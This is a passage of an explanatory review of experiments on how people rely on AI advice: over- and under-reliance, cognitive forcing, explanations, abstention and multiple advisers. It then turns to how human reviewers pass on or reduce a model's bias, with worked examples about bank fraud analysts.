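Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance. People accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time with it, compared with 64% when they saw the advice straight away. But they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI, and under-reliance seems to have risen a little. Accuracy rose 19 points on the quarter of meals the AI got wrong and fell about 5 points on the rest, so overall accuracy hardly changed. If these rough figures held elsewhere, cognitive forcing would reduce accuracy with any model that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time.

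The three kinds of forcing had similar effects, so the study gives no reason to prefer asking for a first answer over making people wait. People found the forced versions more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they trusted and liked least, so an employer that chose a design by asking its staff which one they preferred might well choose a bad one.

In the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, answering first did not help people choose when to follow the model.

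### Explanations

Showing people a model's reasons might help them notice when the reasons are bad. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and the two best-known experiments seem to contradict each other.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found no benefit from adding explanations to an AI's recommendations. About 100 people in each condition judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions. The AI was about as accurate as they were, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Everyone who had the AI saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument. On the beer reviews, people who had the AI were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with them. The differences on the other tasks could also have been due to chance.

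On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's preferred answer seemed to make people more likely to accept it, raising accuracy where the AI was right and lowering it where it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanations improved accuracy by 5% where the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes themselves and learned to be wary.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by checking. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI named the correct exit 80% of the time, and for half of the 340 participants it also highlighted a path to the exit it had named. When the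 AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

Highlighting the path made no detectable difference on small or medium mazes, but on the largest ones it led people to accept fewer wrong answers and be more accurate overall. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because following them was nearly as tedious as solving the maze. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

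Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study were too easy for an explanation to save any effort, and that the LSAT arguments were too hard to check. They proposed this account after seeing the results, but it fits both sets of findings. A path through a maze is also easier to check than most explanations, because anyone can see if it crosses a wall, while a highlighted word in a review proves nothing about the rest of the review. Vasconcelos and colleagues also built the mazes so that every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong explanation, but a real model can give a plausible reason for a mistake.

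If a bank analyst is told that a fraud score is high because the applicant has a new email address, she learns something about how the model works, but it doesn't help her decide whether this applicant is honest. If the model showed her two documents with different birth dates, she could look at them and settle the question.

A more recent experiment supports the skeptics. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars' asking prices were reasonable, with AI advice that was right on 75% of the cars. Written explanations did not help them reject wrong advice, but raised the rate at which they accepted right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Under-reliance therefore fell without a clear change in over-reliance. This was still useful because participants needed to follow the AI more, as even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time.

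### Information the model doesn't have

People can also catch a model's mistakes if they have information it lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a model gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest-scoring reports. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the model wrong information, which made some scores wrong.

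The workers had begun to use the scores. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the model was introduced, but their choices matched its scores more closely afterward. Yet they were less likely to follow the scores that were wrong. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. After investigating, the agency opened a case for more than half of the underrated reports and only 15% of the others, so the workers seem to have had good reasons to depart from those scores.

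The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the system marked as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Some of the mistakenly marked reports they investigated may have deserved it anyway, but we can't tell how many the workers would have investigated without the mark.

The workers may not have noticed any errors. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. Someone who weighs both the score and the records will investigate more of the cases that were scored too low, even without suspecting a fault. This works as well for the county as noticing the errors would, but it depends on the workers having independent information and the time to look at it. A model that summarized the records so well that nobody opened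 them could remove this protection.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned to make decisions before there was a score. It is an open question whether people who have a score from the start would do as well.

Nobody randomized which scores were wrong. One part of the fault replaced some of the model's inputs with zeros, so it probably affected families with a history in the records more than others. A worker who checked the records of those families would find something. Comparing wrong scores with right ones therefore also compares different kinds of families. But deliberately giving real children wrong scores would be unethical, so evidence of this kind may be the best available from real decisions.

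### Pay and time

If people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answers against the benefit, paying them more for right answers should make them check more. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people one cent for each large maze they solved correctly in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, in random order. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the pay was higher. The researchers measured only over-reliance, but people had no reason to reject good advice because the bonus rewarded right answers.

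The bonus in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiment undid only part of the harm from wrong answers. This may be because people can't work out a forgotten detail by trying harder, whereas they can usually solve a maze by spending longer on it.

Time pressure should increase over-reliance, the opposite of the effect of pay, because it makes checking harder. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite older studies in which time pressure and complex tasks seemed to increase over-reliance. The maze experiments had a similar result for complexity, with people accepting more wrong answers on medium mazes than on small ones. But those experiments didn't vary the time available, so the effect of deadlines is only a prediction. A bank that sets its analysts an hourly target for applications may be unintentionally discouraging them from checking.

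### Feedback

People who learn whether they were right can also learn how good the model is. Bansal and colleagues told participants the right answer after every question. One person judging book reviews stopped taking the AI's advice after two mistakes. Another, judging beer reviews, got several wrong alone and then followed the AI every time. In a sample of participants' descriptions of their approach, 30% of those judging book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering LSAT questions.

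The feedback could have caused these differences, but everyone received it, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. The comparison across experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* favors feedback, but the cause is equally uncertain. Many researchers withhold feedback to keep people's opinion of the AI constant while they test something else.

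Real feedback is often one-sided as well as late. A bank, for example, finds out which of the applicants it accepted were fraudsters, but not which of those it declined were honest. An analyst who learned only from these outcomes could become steadily more willing to follow advice to decline, no matter how many of those recommendations were wrong.

### Several AI advisers

People can easily ask several AI models the same question to catch errors. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want a second date. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right in 70% of cases.

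If the AIs had made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three AIs and 84% with five. Their mistakes must have overlapped, because they were all simple models trained on the same 500 cases. People with three AIs were still more accurate than people with one on two of the three tasks, averaging 73.7% against 70.6% on income. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. Giving the AIs names, faces and a chatty tone made no difference to accuracy or reliance.

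The number of advisers had little effect on how often people switched their answer, but agreement among them mattered a lot, as in the income task with five advisers.

| | All five agreed | One disagreed | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the majority when it was right | 99% | 80% | 31% |
| Kept their own answer when the majority was wrong | 20% | 51% | 68% |

When one AI dissented, people were less likely to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. On the other two tasks the pattern was less clear, and with a three-to-two split people's accuracy did not improve after they saw the advice. The researchers randomized the number of advisers, but not whether the advisers agreed. AIs tend to agree on easy cases, so some of the difference between the columns comes from how hard the cases were.

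Participants had good reason to follow a unanimous panel more readily, because unanimous panels in this experiment were usually right. In the used-car experiment, people also followed the AI more readily when its assessments agreed, although agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. The AI based one assessment on the photos, another on the technical specifications, and a third on everything together. The researchers chose cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two partial assessments agreed. They showed the partial assessments to a random half of the participants.

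When the two partial assessments agreed, seeing them raised the rate at which people accepted correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. People took the agreement as proof that the advice was right. When the assessments conflicted, seeing them had almost no effect on either rate. Splitting the advice by type of evidence therefore reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance, which is not what its designers hoped.

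Both partial assessments also came from the same language model, which could easily make the same mistake twice. An analyst who sees that a "document check" and a "spending check" both point to fraud would need to know whether the checks are independent before relying on their agreement.

### Confidence and silence

A model's confidence figure can show people when it might be wrong. The AI in Bansal and colleagues' beer and book experiments gave such a figure. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was most confident, and on 18 of the other 25. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's 25 most confident answers and judged the rest alone, with the same 82% accuracy, would have scored 89%. People who saw the confidence figures also averaged 89%, though we don't know that they used this method, and the low-confidence reviews were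 probably harder for people too.

The experiment had no group that saw recommendations without confidence figures, so it can't show how much the figures added. Buçinca and colleagues did make that kind of comparison, and participants who saw a note about the AI's confidence when it was unsure did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people reasons for the AI's second choice when its confidence in its first was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their accuracy did not improve. An analyst can correctly suspect that a recommendation is wrong and still not know the right answer.

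An AI can also abstain, giving no advice on some cases. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. For a random half of the people, the AI replied "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone got advice.

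The effect of letting the AI abstain depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the 115 who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% with an AI that sometimes abstained. Among everyone else it was 73.4% and 68.1%, a drop that may be due to chance. Abstention cut the gap between the groups from 35 points to 15, but the average, weighted by group size, was about 64.5% in both conditions. Reporting only the average would have suggested that abstention had no effect.

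Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing patience. When their first answer was wrong, experts who got constant advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on but 41.4% later, while acceptance among the others held steady or rose slightly. Advice also creates work because people have to decide whether to consult, follow or disregard it, a point the paper takes from Snyder, Keppler and Leider's *Algorithm reliance: Fast and slow* (2026). Experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but this accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

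The AI's advice was always good in this experiment, so accepting more of it could never be over-reliance. The AI also abstained at random, whereas a real system would abstain when it was unsure, which should make its remaining advice better. But the self-rated experts might then accept its confident mistakes more readily too, which this experiment could not test.

### Do people become more alike?

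Apart from abstention, there is little evidence that any of these measures narrows the differences between people. Buçinca and colleagues worried that cognitive forcing might widen them, so they split participants by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys hard thinking. With cognitive forcing, the rate at which people accepted the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57% among those with a high need for cognition. It fell from 50% to 37% among those with a low need, which was not statistically significant.

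That doesn't establish that forcing helped one group more than the other, because the difference between drops of 20 and 13 points could easily be due to chance. Oddly, the people who enjoyed thinking accepted more of the wrong advice, apparently because the others more often chose a wrong ingredient that the AI hadn't suggested.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people enjoy thinking hard. On the largest mazes, this trait made no detectable difference to how much explanations helped. On medium mazes, an unplanned analysis suggested that explanations reduced over-reliance more among people who don't enjoy thinking hard, which would narrow the gap between them and people who do.

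Tsuchiya and Baba report how much the switch fraction varied between people. In the income task, its standard deviation was 30 points with one adviser, 22 with three and 24 with five. In the dating task, it rose from 22 to 25 to 29, so more advisers did not consistently make people more alike. Chance accounts for only part of the variation between people. Judging by the averages, each person in the income task with one adviser initially disagreed with it on about 15 cases. If everyone had been equally likely to switch, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 13 points, compared with the 30 observed.

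Researchers should measure how much people differ in their response to advice, because differences in accuracy may not reveal this. In the used-car experiment, accuracy varied between people by 11.5 points, about what luck alone would produce over 16 cars, but people may still have deferred to different degrees.

None of these studies of pay, time pressure, feedback and extra information reports whether the most and least deferential people moved closer together. Some of the data may already exist. Buçinca and colleagues had each person work under two conditions, and Vasconcelos and colleagues paid each person at both rates, so it should be possible to check whether the people who deferred most also changed most. But each person saw only a few wrong recommendations in each condition, so luck could distort the comparison, as it did with the radiologists. A bank could avoid this by switching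 a measure on and off at random over several months and comparing how often each analyst followed right and wrong advice with and without it.

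## Does a person who follows a biased model pass its bias on?

Most research on reliance measures whether people make more correct decisions. An honest 60-year-old who can't open a bank account is more concerned with whether mistakes fall on people like her more often than on others. An analyst who uses a model's advice can reduce or increase that disparity.

Suppose the analyst reviews every application with the model's advice in view. For honest applicants of a given age group, call the share the model wrongly advises her to decline f, the share she would wrongly decline on her own h, and her follow rate r. By the same reasoning as for accuracy, the share she ends up declining is

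(1 − r)h + rf.

Her decisions can therefore be unequal because she follows a biased model equally often for both groups (f differs between the groups), follows a fair model more often for one group than for the other (r differs), or overrides a fair model with a bias of her own (h differs). In these invented examples, each cell gives the figure for applicants under 50, then for those aged 50 and over.

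| | Model's false positive rate | Analyst's rate alone | Follow rate | Final false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a biased model evenly | 4%, 12% | 5%, 5% | 70%, 70% | 4.3%, 9.9% |
| Follows a fair model unevenly | 8%, 8% | 3%, 3% | 50%, 90% | 5.5%, 7.5% |
| Overrides a fair model with her own bias | 4%, 4% | 5%, 15% | 70%, 70% | 4.3%, 7.3% |

An analyst with no bias of her own who follows a biased model at the same rate r for both groups passes on a share r of its group gap, here 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points. A colleague with a follow rate of 0.2 would pass on only 1.6 points, so it matters which of them handles an application. In the last row, the analyst's own group gap is 10 points, and following the model reduces it to 3. Following a model can therefore spread bias or reduce it, depending on whether the model is fairer than the person.

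### Bidding with a biased model

In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023), 459 people acted as travel agents bidding for one-night stays in New York. They saw their client's maximum price and the details of a real Airbnb listing, including the host's race. A bid below the host's hidden asking price earned nothing, and a successful bid earned half of what it saved the client. The best bid was therefore at or just above the asking price, and most participants had an AI model that predicted that price.

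Among listings that the researchers matched on features such as size, reviews and neighborhood, Black hosts charged an average of $134.60 and white hosts $161.80. A model trained on such data without restriction learned to predict lower prices for Black hosts. The researchers trained a second model under a constraint that made its predictions nearly independent of race.

People without an AI bid about the same to Black and white hosts. With the low-bias model, the median participant bid 0.4% of the client's budget less to Black hosts than to white hosts. With the high-bias model, the difference was 8.2%, or about $16 on a $200 budget. Everyone also bid on two very similar listings whose hosts were of different races, and the gap was again larger with the high-bias model (3.2%) than with the low-bias one (0.8%).

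Half of the participants who had a model also saw colors marking which features had raised or lowered its prediction. Across both models, these explanations widened the median gap from 1.1% to 2.3% of the budget. With the high-bias model, the colors consistently marked a host being Black as a reason for a lower price. Wang and colleagues suggest that people saw this as a pattern the model had discovered rather than a fault. Participants could also profit from using the pattern the explanations revealed, because Black hosts did ask for less on average.

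The bidders followed the high-bias model unevenly. When its prediction was lower than the average bid of people without an AI, it pulled bids down more for Black hosts than for white hosts. With the low-bias model, there was almost no such difference. A biased model can therefore lead people to follow it unevenly, so in practice the model's bias and people's uneven reliance on it are hard to separate.

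### After the model is gone

After ten bids with the AI, participants made ten more without it, and there were no significant differences in fairness between the groups. This suggests that the bias disappears once the model is removed, but *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) found that it persisted.

Participants judged whether images had more dark or light cells, which supposedly showed whether a patient had a made-up disease. The task did not involve bias against any group of people. A simulated AI was right on 50 of 60 images and wrong on the other ten, which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. In one experiment, 199 people did the task, some with the AI and some without, and then all worked alone. Those with the AI misclassified 35% of these ten images, compared with 6% for the others. When working alone, they still misclassified 18% of new images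 of this kind, compared with 5% for those who had never had the AI. They also tended to classify images with equal numbers of dark and light cells the way the AI's mistakes suggested.

In another experiment, 197 people worked through 40 images with the AI and 40 without it, some starting with the AI and others without. Those who started with the AI got 37% of the problem images wrong, then 33% when they worked alone. Those who started alone got 7% wrong, then 37% with the AI. Vicente and Matute had expected practice without the AI to protect people, but it didn't. Noticing the AI's mistakes, which 81% of participants reported, didn't protect them either.

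The bidders' short exposure may explain why they didn't keep the model's bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that ten tasks were too few for people to learn from the AI, and that people couldn't tell if its patterns were worth learning because they didn't see how their bids had done until the end. Vicente and Matute's AI also repeated one definite mistake, which is easier to learn than a tendency to predict lower prices. Another possibility is that people are more willing to treat groups differently when a machine gives them a reason. Automation researchers call this a "moral buffer", meaning that people feel less responsible when a system seems to be in charge.

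Other evidence also suggests a lasting effect. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI became more biased themselves across several kinds of judgment. A bank that replaces an unfair fraud model should probably check whether its analysts still show the old model's bias.

### Following a score more for one group

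The best-known evidence that people follow advice unevenly comes from predictions about American defendants. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), 1,156 people recruited online each assessed 40 defendants, estimating the risk that each one would be rearrested or fail to appear in court if released before trial. Most participants also saw a model's risk score. The score did not use race, but each defendant's description included it.

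Green and Chen measured the score's influence much like the weight of advice, using the average estimate of people who hadn't seen the score as the starting point. When the score was higher than this average, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. If people who hadn't seen the score put a defendant's risk at 30% on average and the score was 50%, people who saw it would settle on about 40% for a Black defendant and 32% for a white one.

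The score influenced participants unevenly however the researchers presented it, but the unevenness was smallest when people made their own estimate first. The difference in influence fell from 0.38 to 0.07. Part of this drop may be due to how the researchers measured influence, because for this group they measured it from each person's own first estimate. But the gap also shrank on a measure that was the same for everyone. Relative to the score, people rated Black defendants 2.3 points riskier than white defendants when they simply saw the score, and 0.6 points riskier when they had made their own estimate first.

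Telling people the true outcome after each prediction produced the widest gap, 4.1 points. Each outcome was either yes or no, and many participants responded by moving their estimates towards 0% or 100%. So although feedback may help people learn how reliable a model is, it can do harm when it consists of single outcomes that depend largely on chance.

The experiment didn't isolate the effect of race. Black defendants in the sample had an average of 4.6 prior arrests and white defendants 2.2, so some of the difference in influence may reflect how people read a long criminal record. The participants weren't judges either. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2018 study of Kentucky courts by Stevenson, who found that judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black ones.

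### Three Dutch surveys

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc avoided the problem of different cases by changing only a name. In three survey experiments, they asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a school board that had to dismiss one of three new teachers. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, others that human experts had, and both groups read that it was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so people had to choose which to believe.

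Most people believed the written evaluation. In the two surveys of the public, with 605 and 904 participants, 11.1% let the lowest-scoring teacher go when the score came from an algorithm and 10.5% when it came from experts. In the third survey, of 1,345 civil servants, the figures were 4.8% and 8.6%, so the civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the experts. These results don't suggest automation bias in the sense of trusting a machine over a person.

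The second and third surveys also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Half of the participants saw a Dutch surname for the teacher with the lowest score, and the rest saw El Amrani, a surname common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The table shows the share of participants of Dutch descent who let this teacher go.

| | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
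|---|---|---|
| Public, all advice | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Public, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, experts' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, all advice | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the public followed advice selectively whether it came from a person or an algorithm, but the evidence is fairly weak. The overall difference in the public survey is between 47 of 383 people and 35 of 409, and it is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which the researchers had planned in advance. Nearly all of that difference comes from people who saw the experts' score. Among people who saw the algorithm's score, the difference was only one percentage point. The gap between the two kinds of advice could be chance, but the survey is still poor evidence about algorithms in particular.

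The design also can't show whether people followed the advice unevenly or simply preferred to dismiss El Amrani. Someone who would have dismissed her without seeing a score counts as having followed it. A group that saw only the written evaluations would have shown how many people would have dismissed her anyway.

### Why the civil servants may have differed

The civil servants were less likely to let the teacher go when she had a Moroccan name, with both kinds of advice. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had selected benefit claims for closer checks with an algorithm that used nationality as a factor. Officials then examined the claims and wrongly accused thousands of families, many of Moroccan, Turkish or Caribbean origin, of fraud. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

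Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think that the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. A third of them mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap in trust between the algorithm and the experts was smaller and not significant (6.9% against 8.8%). This supports the idea that the scandal reduced trust in algorithms. We can infer less about the teacher's name, because the researchers didn't report the same comparison for it.

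Other explanations are also possible. The survey panel had links to the government, so civil servants may have given the answers they thought they should, even though the researchers promised anonymity. The civil servants were also older than the public sample, more often men and more highly educated. Their version of the task always gave the teacher with the lowest score the most positive written evaluation, which made it harder to justify dismissing her. The small effect among the public may also have been partly luck, which would leave less of a difference to explain. There was no survey of civil servants from before the scandal to compare with.

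If the scandal changed the civil servants' behavior, nobody knows how long the change lasted. They also treated the two names unequally, with more leniency towards the Moroccan one. The equivalent in the bank would be an analyst who hears that the model is unfair to older applicants and starts overriding its correct warnings about them.

### When a fair model leaves a biased person unchanged

Organizations often try to make a model fair by removing protected characteristics, such as age or race, from its inputs. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) showed mathematically that this can make decisions less fair when a biased person has the final say.

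In a hypothetical pool of applicants, half are older and half are younger, and they look alike in every recorded respect except age. The fraud rate is 11% among the older applicants and 9% among the younger ones, but the analyst believes the rates are 20% and 10%. She overestimates both the overall rate (15% instead of 10%) and the gap between the groups (10 points instead of 2).

1. The bank gives her a score that ignores age. It puts every applicant's risk at 10%.
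2. She learns that fraud is rarer than she thought. If she gives her own belief and the score equal weight, she lowers her overall estimate from 15% to 12.5%.
3. The score contains no information about the difference between old and young, so she has no reason to change her mind about it. She now puts the risk at 17.5% for older applicants and 7.5% for younger ones, still 10 points apart.
4. Suppose that the bank gives her a score that uses age instead. It says 11% for older applicants and 9% for younger ones. Giving it equal weight again, she arrives at 15.5% and 9.5%, which are 6 points apart.

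| | Older | Younger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without age, applied automatically | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Score with age, applied automatically | 11% | 9% | 2 points |
| Analyst alone | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Analyst with the score without age | 17.5% | 7.5% | 10 points |
| Analyst with the score with age | 15.5% | 9.5% | 6 points |

If the bank applied the scores automatically, removing age would eliminate the difference, but when the analyst decides, removing age leaves a larger difference than keeping it. The score with age also brings her estimates closer to the truth for both groups, so in this example the bank doesn't have to choose between accuracy and equal treatment.

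In general, if she believes that the difference is δ and it is really Δ, a score that includes the group leaves her with a difference of

(1 − w)δ + wΔ,

while a score that leaves out the group keeps it at δ. The weight w that she gives to the score is nτ² ÷ (nτ² + 2σ²), where n is the number of past cases behind the score, half of them from each group, τ² is how uncertain she is about each group's average, and σ² is how much individual cases vary. A score based on many cases moves her almost to the truth, unless she is so sure of her belief that no evidence could change it.

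The result depends on her overestimating the real difference, since the same score would widen the gap if she had underestimated it. She also has to combine her beliefs with the score as a statistician would, which the experiments on reliance give little reason to expect. A real difference in the data may come from past discrimination, which a score that includes the group would then pass on. Using a protected characteristic may also be illegal. Gillis and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons to leave such characteristics out, but argue that nobody can judge the choice from the score alone.

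In one experiment, 1,241 people predicted others' scores on a math test from their age, gender and education. Participants also saw the average score of earlier test-takers, either for men and women together or separately by gender. Those who saw the joint average predicted that men would do better, although women had done better. Those who saw separate averages predicted about the same scores for both.

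These preliminary results match the theory's prediction, but for a somewhat different reason. People who saw the joint averages misjudged how the link between education and math scores differs between men and women, and fewer of the women had degrees. They didn't seem to think that women were worse at math than similar men, since they rated the two about equally when the researchers compared men and women with the same mix of ages and education.

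### Fair advice that people don't expect

People may also reject a fair model because its advice doesn't match their own pattern of decisions. In *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, on credit applications and on whether offenders would reoffend. Participants decided each case, saw advice from an AI that either did or didn't favor one gender, and decided again. The researchers measured gender bias as the difference in acceptance rates between men and women.

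Participants thought the AI was fairer, and overrode it less often, the closer its gender bias was to their own. Some participants made decisions that treated men and women unequally even when the AI's recommendations were equal. Explaining how the AI worked had no significant effect on how fair people thought it was.

The researchers randomly assigned the AI's bias but not the participants', so people with different biases may have differed in other ways. The link with overriding may also be partly arithmetical, because someone whose acceptance rates for men and women differ from the AI's must disagree with it on some cases, and so has more advice to override. Each person in the credit experiment judged only ten applicants, so changing one decision could change their measured bias a lot. Still, the results from Zipperling and colleagues are a good reason to measure the final decisions after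 making a model fairer, because some of the improvement may not reach the applicants.

### Do people correct a model's bias?

The bidders' offers in New York were less biased against Black hosts than the predictions of the AI they used. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people can partly correct a model's bias. But an unbiased person who follows a biased model only part of the time will also pass on only part of its bias, even without noticing it. If the bidders were correcting the bias, they would have resisted the biased predictions more than other predictions. They resisted them less, since the high-bias model lowered their bids to Black hosts more than their bids to white hosts.

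The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County are a better example because they were less likely to follow the model's scores when the scores were wrong. A 2022 version of that study found smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities in the workers' decisions than in the model's scores. If the workers were less biased than the model, ignoring some scores at random would also have reduced the disparities, but the workers had information about each family that the model lacked.

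Explanations are often proposed as a way to help people notice bias. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to judge from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. All participants got the same recommendations, whose mistakes tended to follow gender stereotypes. One group also saw gendered words highlighted, a second saw job-relevant words highlighted, and a third saw no explanation.

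Neither gendered nor job-related highlights in the explanations made people more accurate or better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Gendered highlights led people to reject more recommendations that fitted the stereotype, whether or not they were right, which narrowed the difference in error rates between men and women. Job-related highlights led people to follow such recommendations more often, which widened the difference.

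Suppose the AI labels ten women as teachers, and four of them are really professors. A person who rejects half of these labels without telling right from wrong will correct two mistakes and make three new ones. Fewer women professors are mislabeled, so the error rates for men and women move closer together, but the total number of mistakes rises from four to five. An employer might accept that result, but the explanations would not have helped people find the AI's errors. The highlights also made identical recommendations look more or less fair, so an explanation that mentions no sensitive words is poor evidence that a model is unbiased.

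These explanations had the opposite effect to those in the bidding experiment, where pointing out race made people's decisions less fair. One likely reason is that bidders could earn more by using the link between race and price, while gendered words probably seemed an obviously bad reason to call someone a teacher.

Another approach is to warn people. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated their cell-image task with different messages about the AI. In one experiment, 175 students were told that 20% of its advice was wrong, that 80% was correct, or nothing about its accuracy. While using the AI, they misclassified 13%, 20% and 29% of the problem images, respectively. Without the AI, they then misclassified 7%, 13% and 19%, but these differences were not significant. The students given no information guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time,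 close to the true figure of 17%. But an error rate doesn't show which cases are wrong, and these students made the most mistakes.

A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes worked better in an experiment with 198 people. It reduced errors on the problem images from about 30% to 17% while people had the AI, and from about 28% to 14% afterwards. But it had no detectable effect on how people classified ambiguous images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In a third experiment, people who had the warning and the AI still made more mistakes than people who had no AI. The warnings did not increase errors on images where the AI was right, but those images were so easy that people needed little help. In a harder task, a warning could also make people less willing to follow good advice.

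The warnings were about errors in general rather than errors that fall on one group. A related problem arises when a model is trained on too many examples of one outcome and then predicts it too often. The 2025 study *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* had 46 people decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from an AI trained either on balanced data or on data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced training made it harder for people to rely on the AI appropriately, while people who used the balanced version got better at this over time.

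The unbalanced AI also seemed to reinforce base rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging how likely it is. Someone who doesn't consider how rare dengue is has little reason to suspect an AI that keeps diagnosing it. The study was small and didn't compare groups of people, but an analyst could easily make the same mistake with a model that flags too many older applicants. Telling her how common fraud is in each age group might help, and Gillis and colleagues' theory predicts that it would if she overestimates the difference between the groups.

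## What happens to fairness when a team mixes reliant and independent reviewers?

Suppose the bank has two analysts and gives each a random half of the applications. One is a reliant reviewer, with a high follow rate of 0.9, and the other is an independent reviewer, with a follow rate of 0.1. The model wrongly advises declining 20% of honest applicants aged 50 and over and 5% of younger ones. Without the model's advice, either analyst would wrongly decline 10% of the older group and 8% of the younger group. These numbers are invented.

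The reliant reviewer wrongly declines 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 19% of honest older applicants. The independent reviewer declines 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%.

| | Older | Younger | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Either analyst alone | 10% | 8% | 2 points |
| Reliant reviewer with the model | 19% | 5.3% | 13.7 points |
| Independent reviewer with the model | 11% | 7.7% | 3.3 points |
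| The two as a team | 15% | 6.5% | 8.5 points |

Call the team's average follow rate R, counting each reviewer in proportion to the files she handles. If the reviewers are equally good alone and the bank assigns files at random, then

team's gap = R × model's gap + (1 − R) × people's own gap.

Here R is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 2 = 8.5 points. The formula doesn't include the spread of follow rates, so two reviewers who each followed the model half the time would also produce a gap of 8.5 points.

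In a mixed team, an applicant's risk depends on who reviews her file. An honest 60-year-old has a 19% chance of a wrongful decline with the reliant reviewer and an 11% chance with the independent one. If both reviewers were moderately reliant, her chance would be 15% with either. A bank that looked only at the gap between groups would not notice this difference.

Adding independent reviewers narrows a team's fairness gap only if their own decisions have a smaller gap than the model's. Independence alone is a poor guide to whether they do. Angelova and colleagues found that only about a tenth of the judges they studied did better than the algorithm when they overrode it.

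A smaller gap can also come partly from treating the other group worse. The independent reviewer declines 7.7% of honest younger applicants, compared with 5.3% for the reliant reviewer. If only a fifth of honest applicants were older, the independent reviewer would decline a slightly larger share of honest applicants overall (8.4% against 8.0%).

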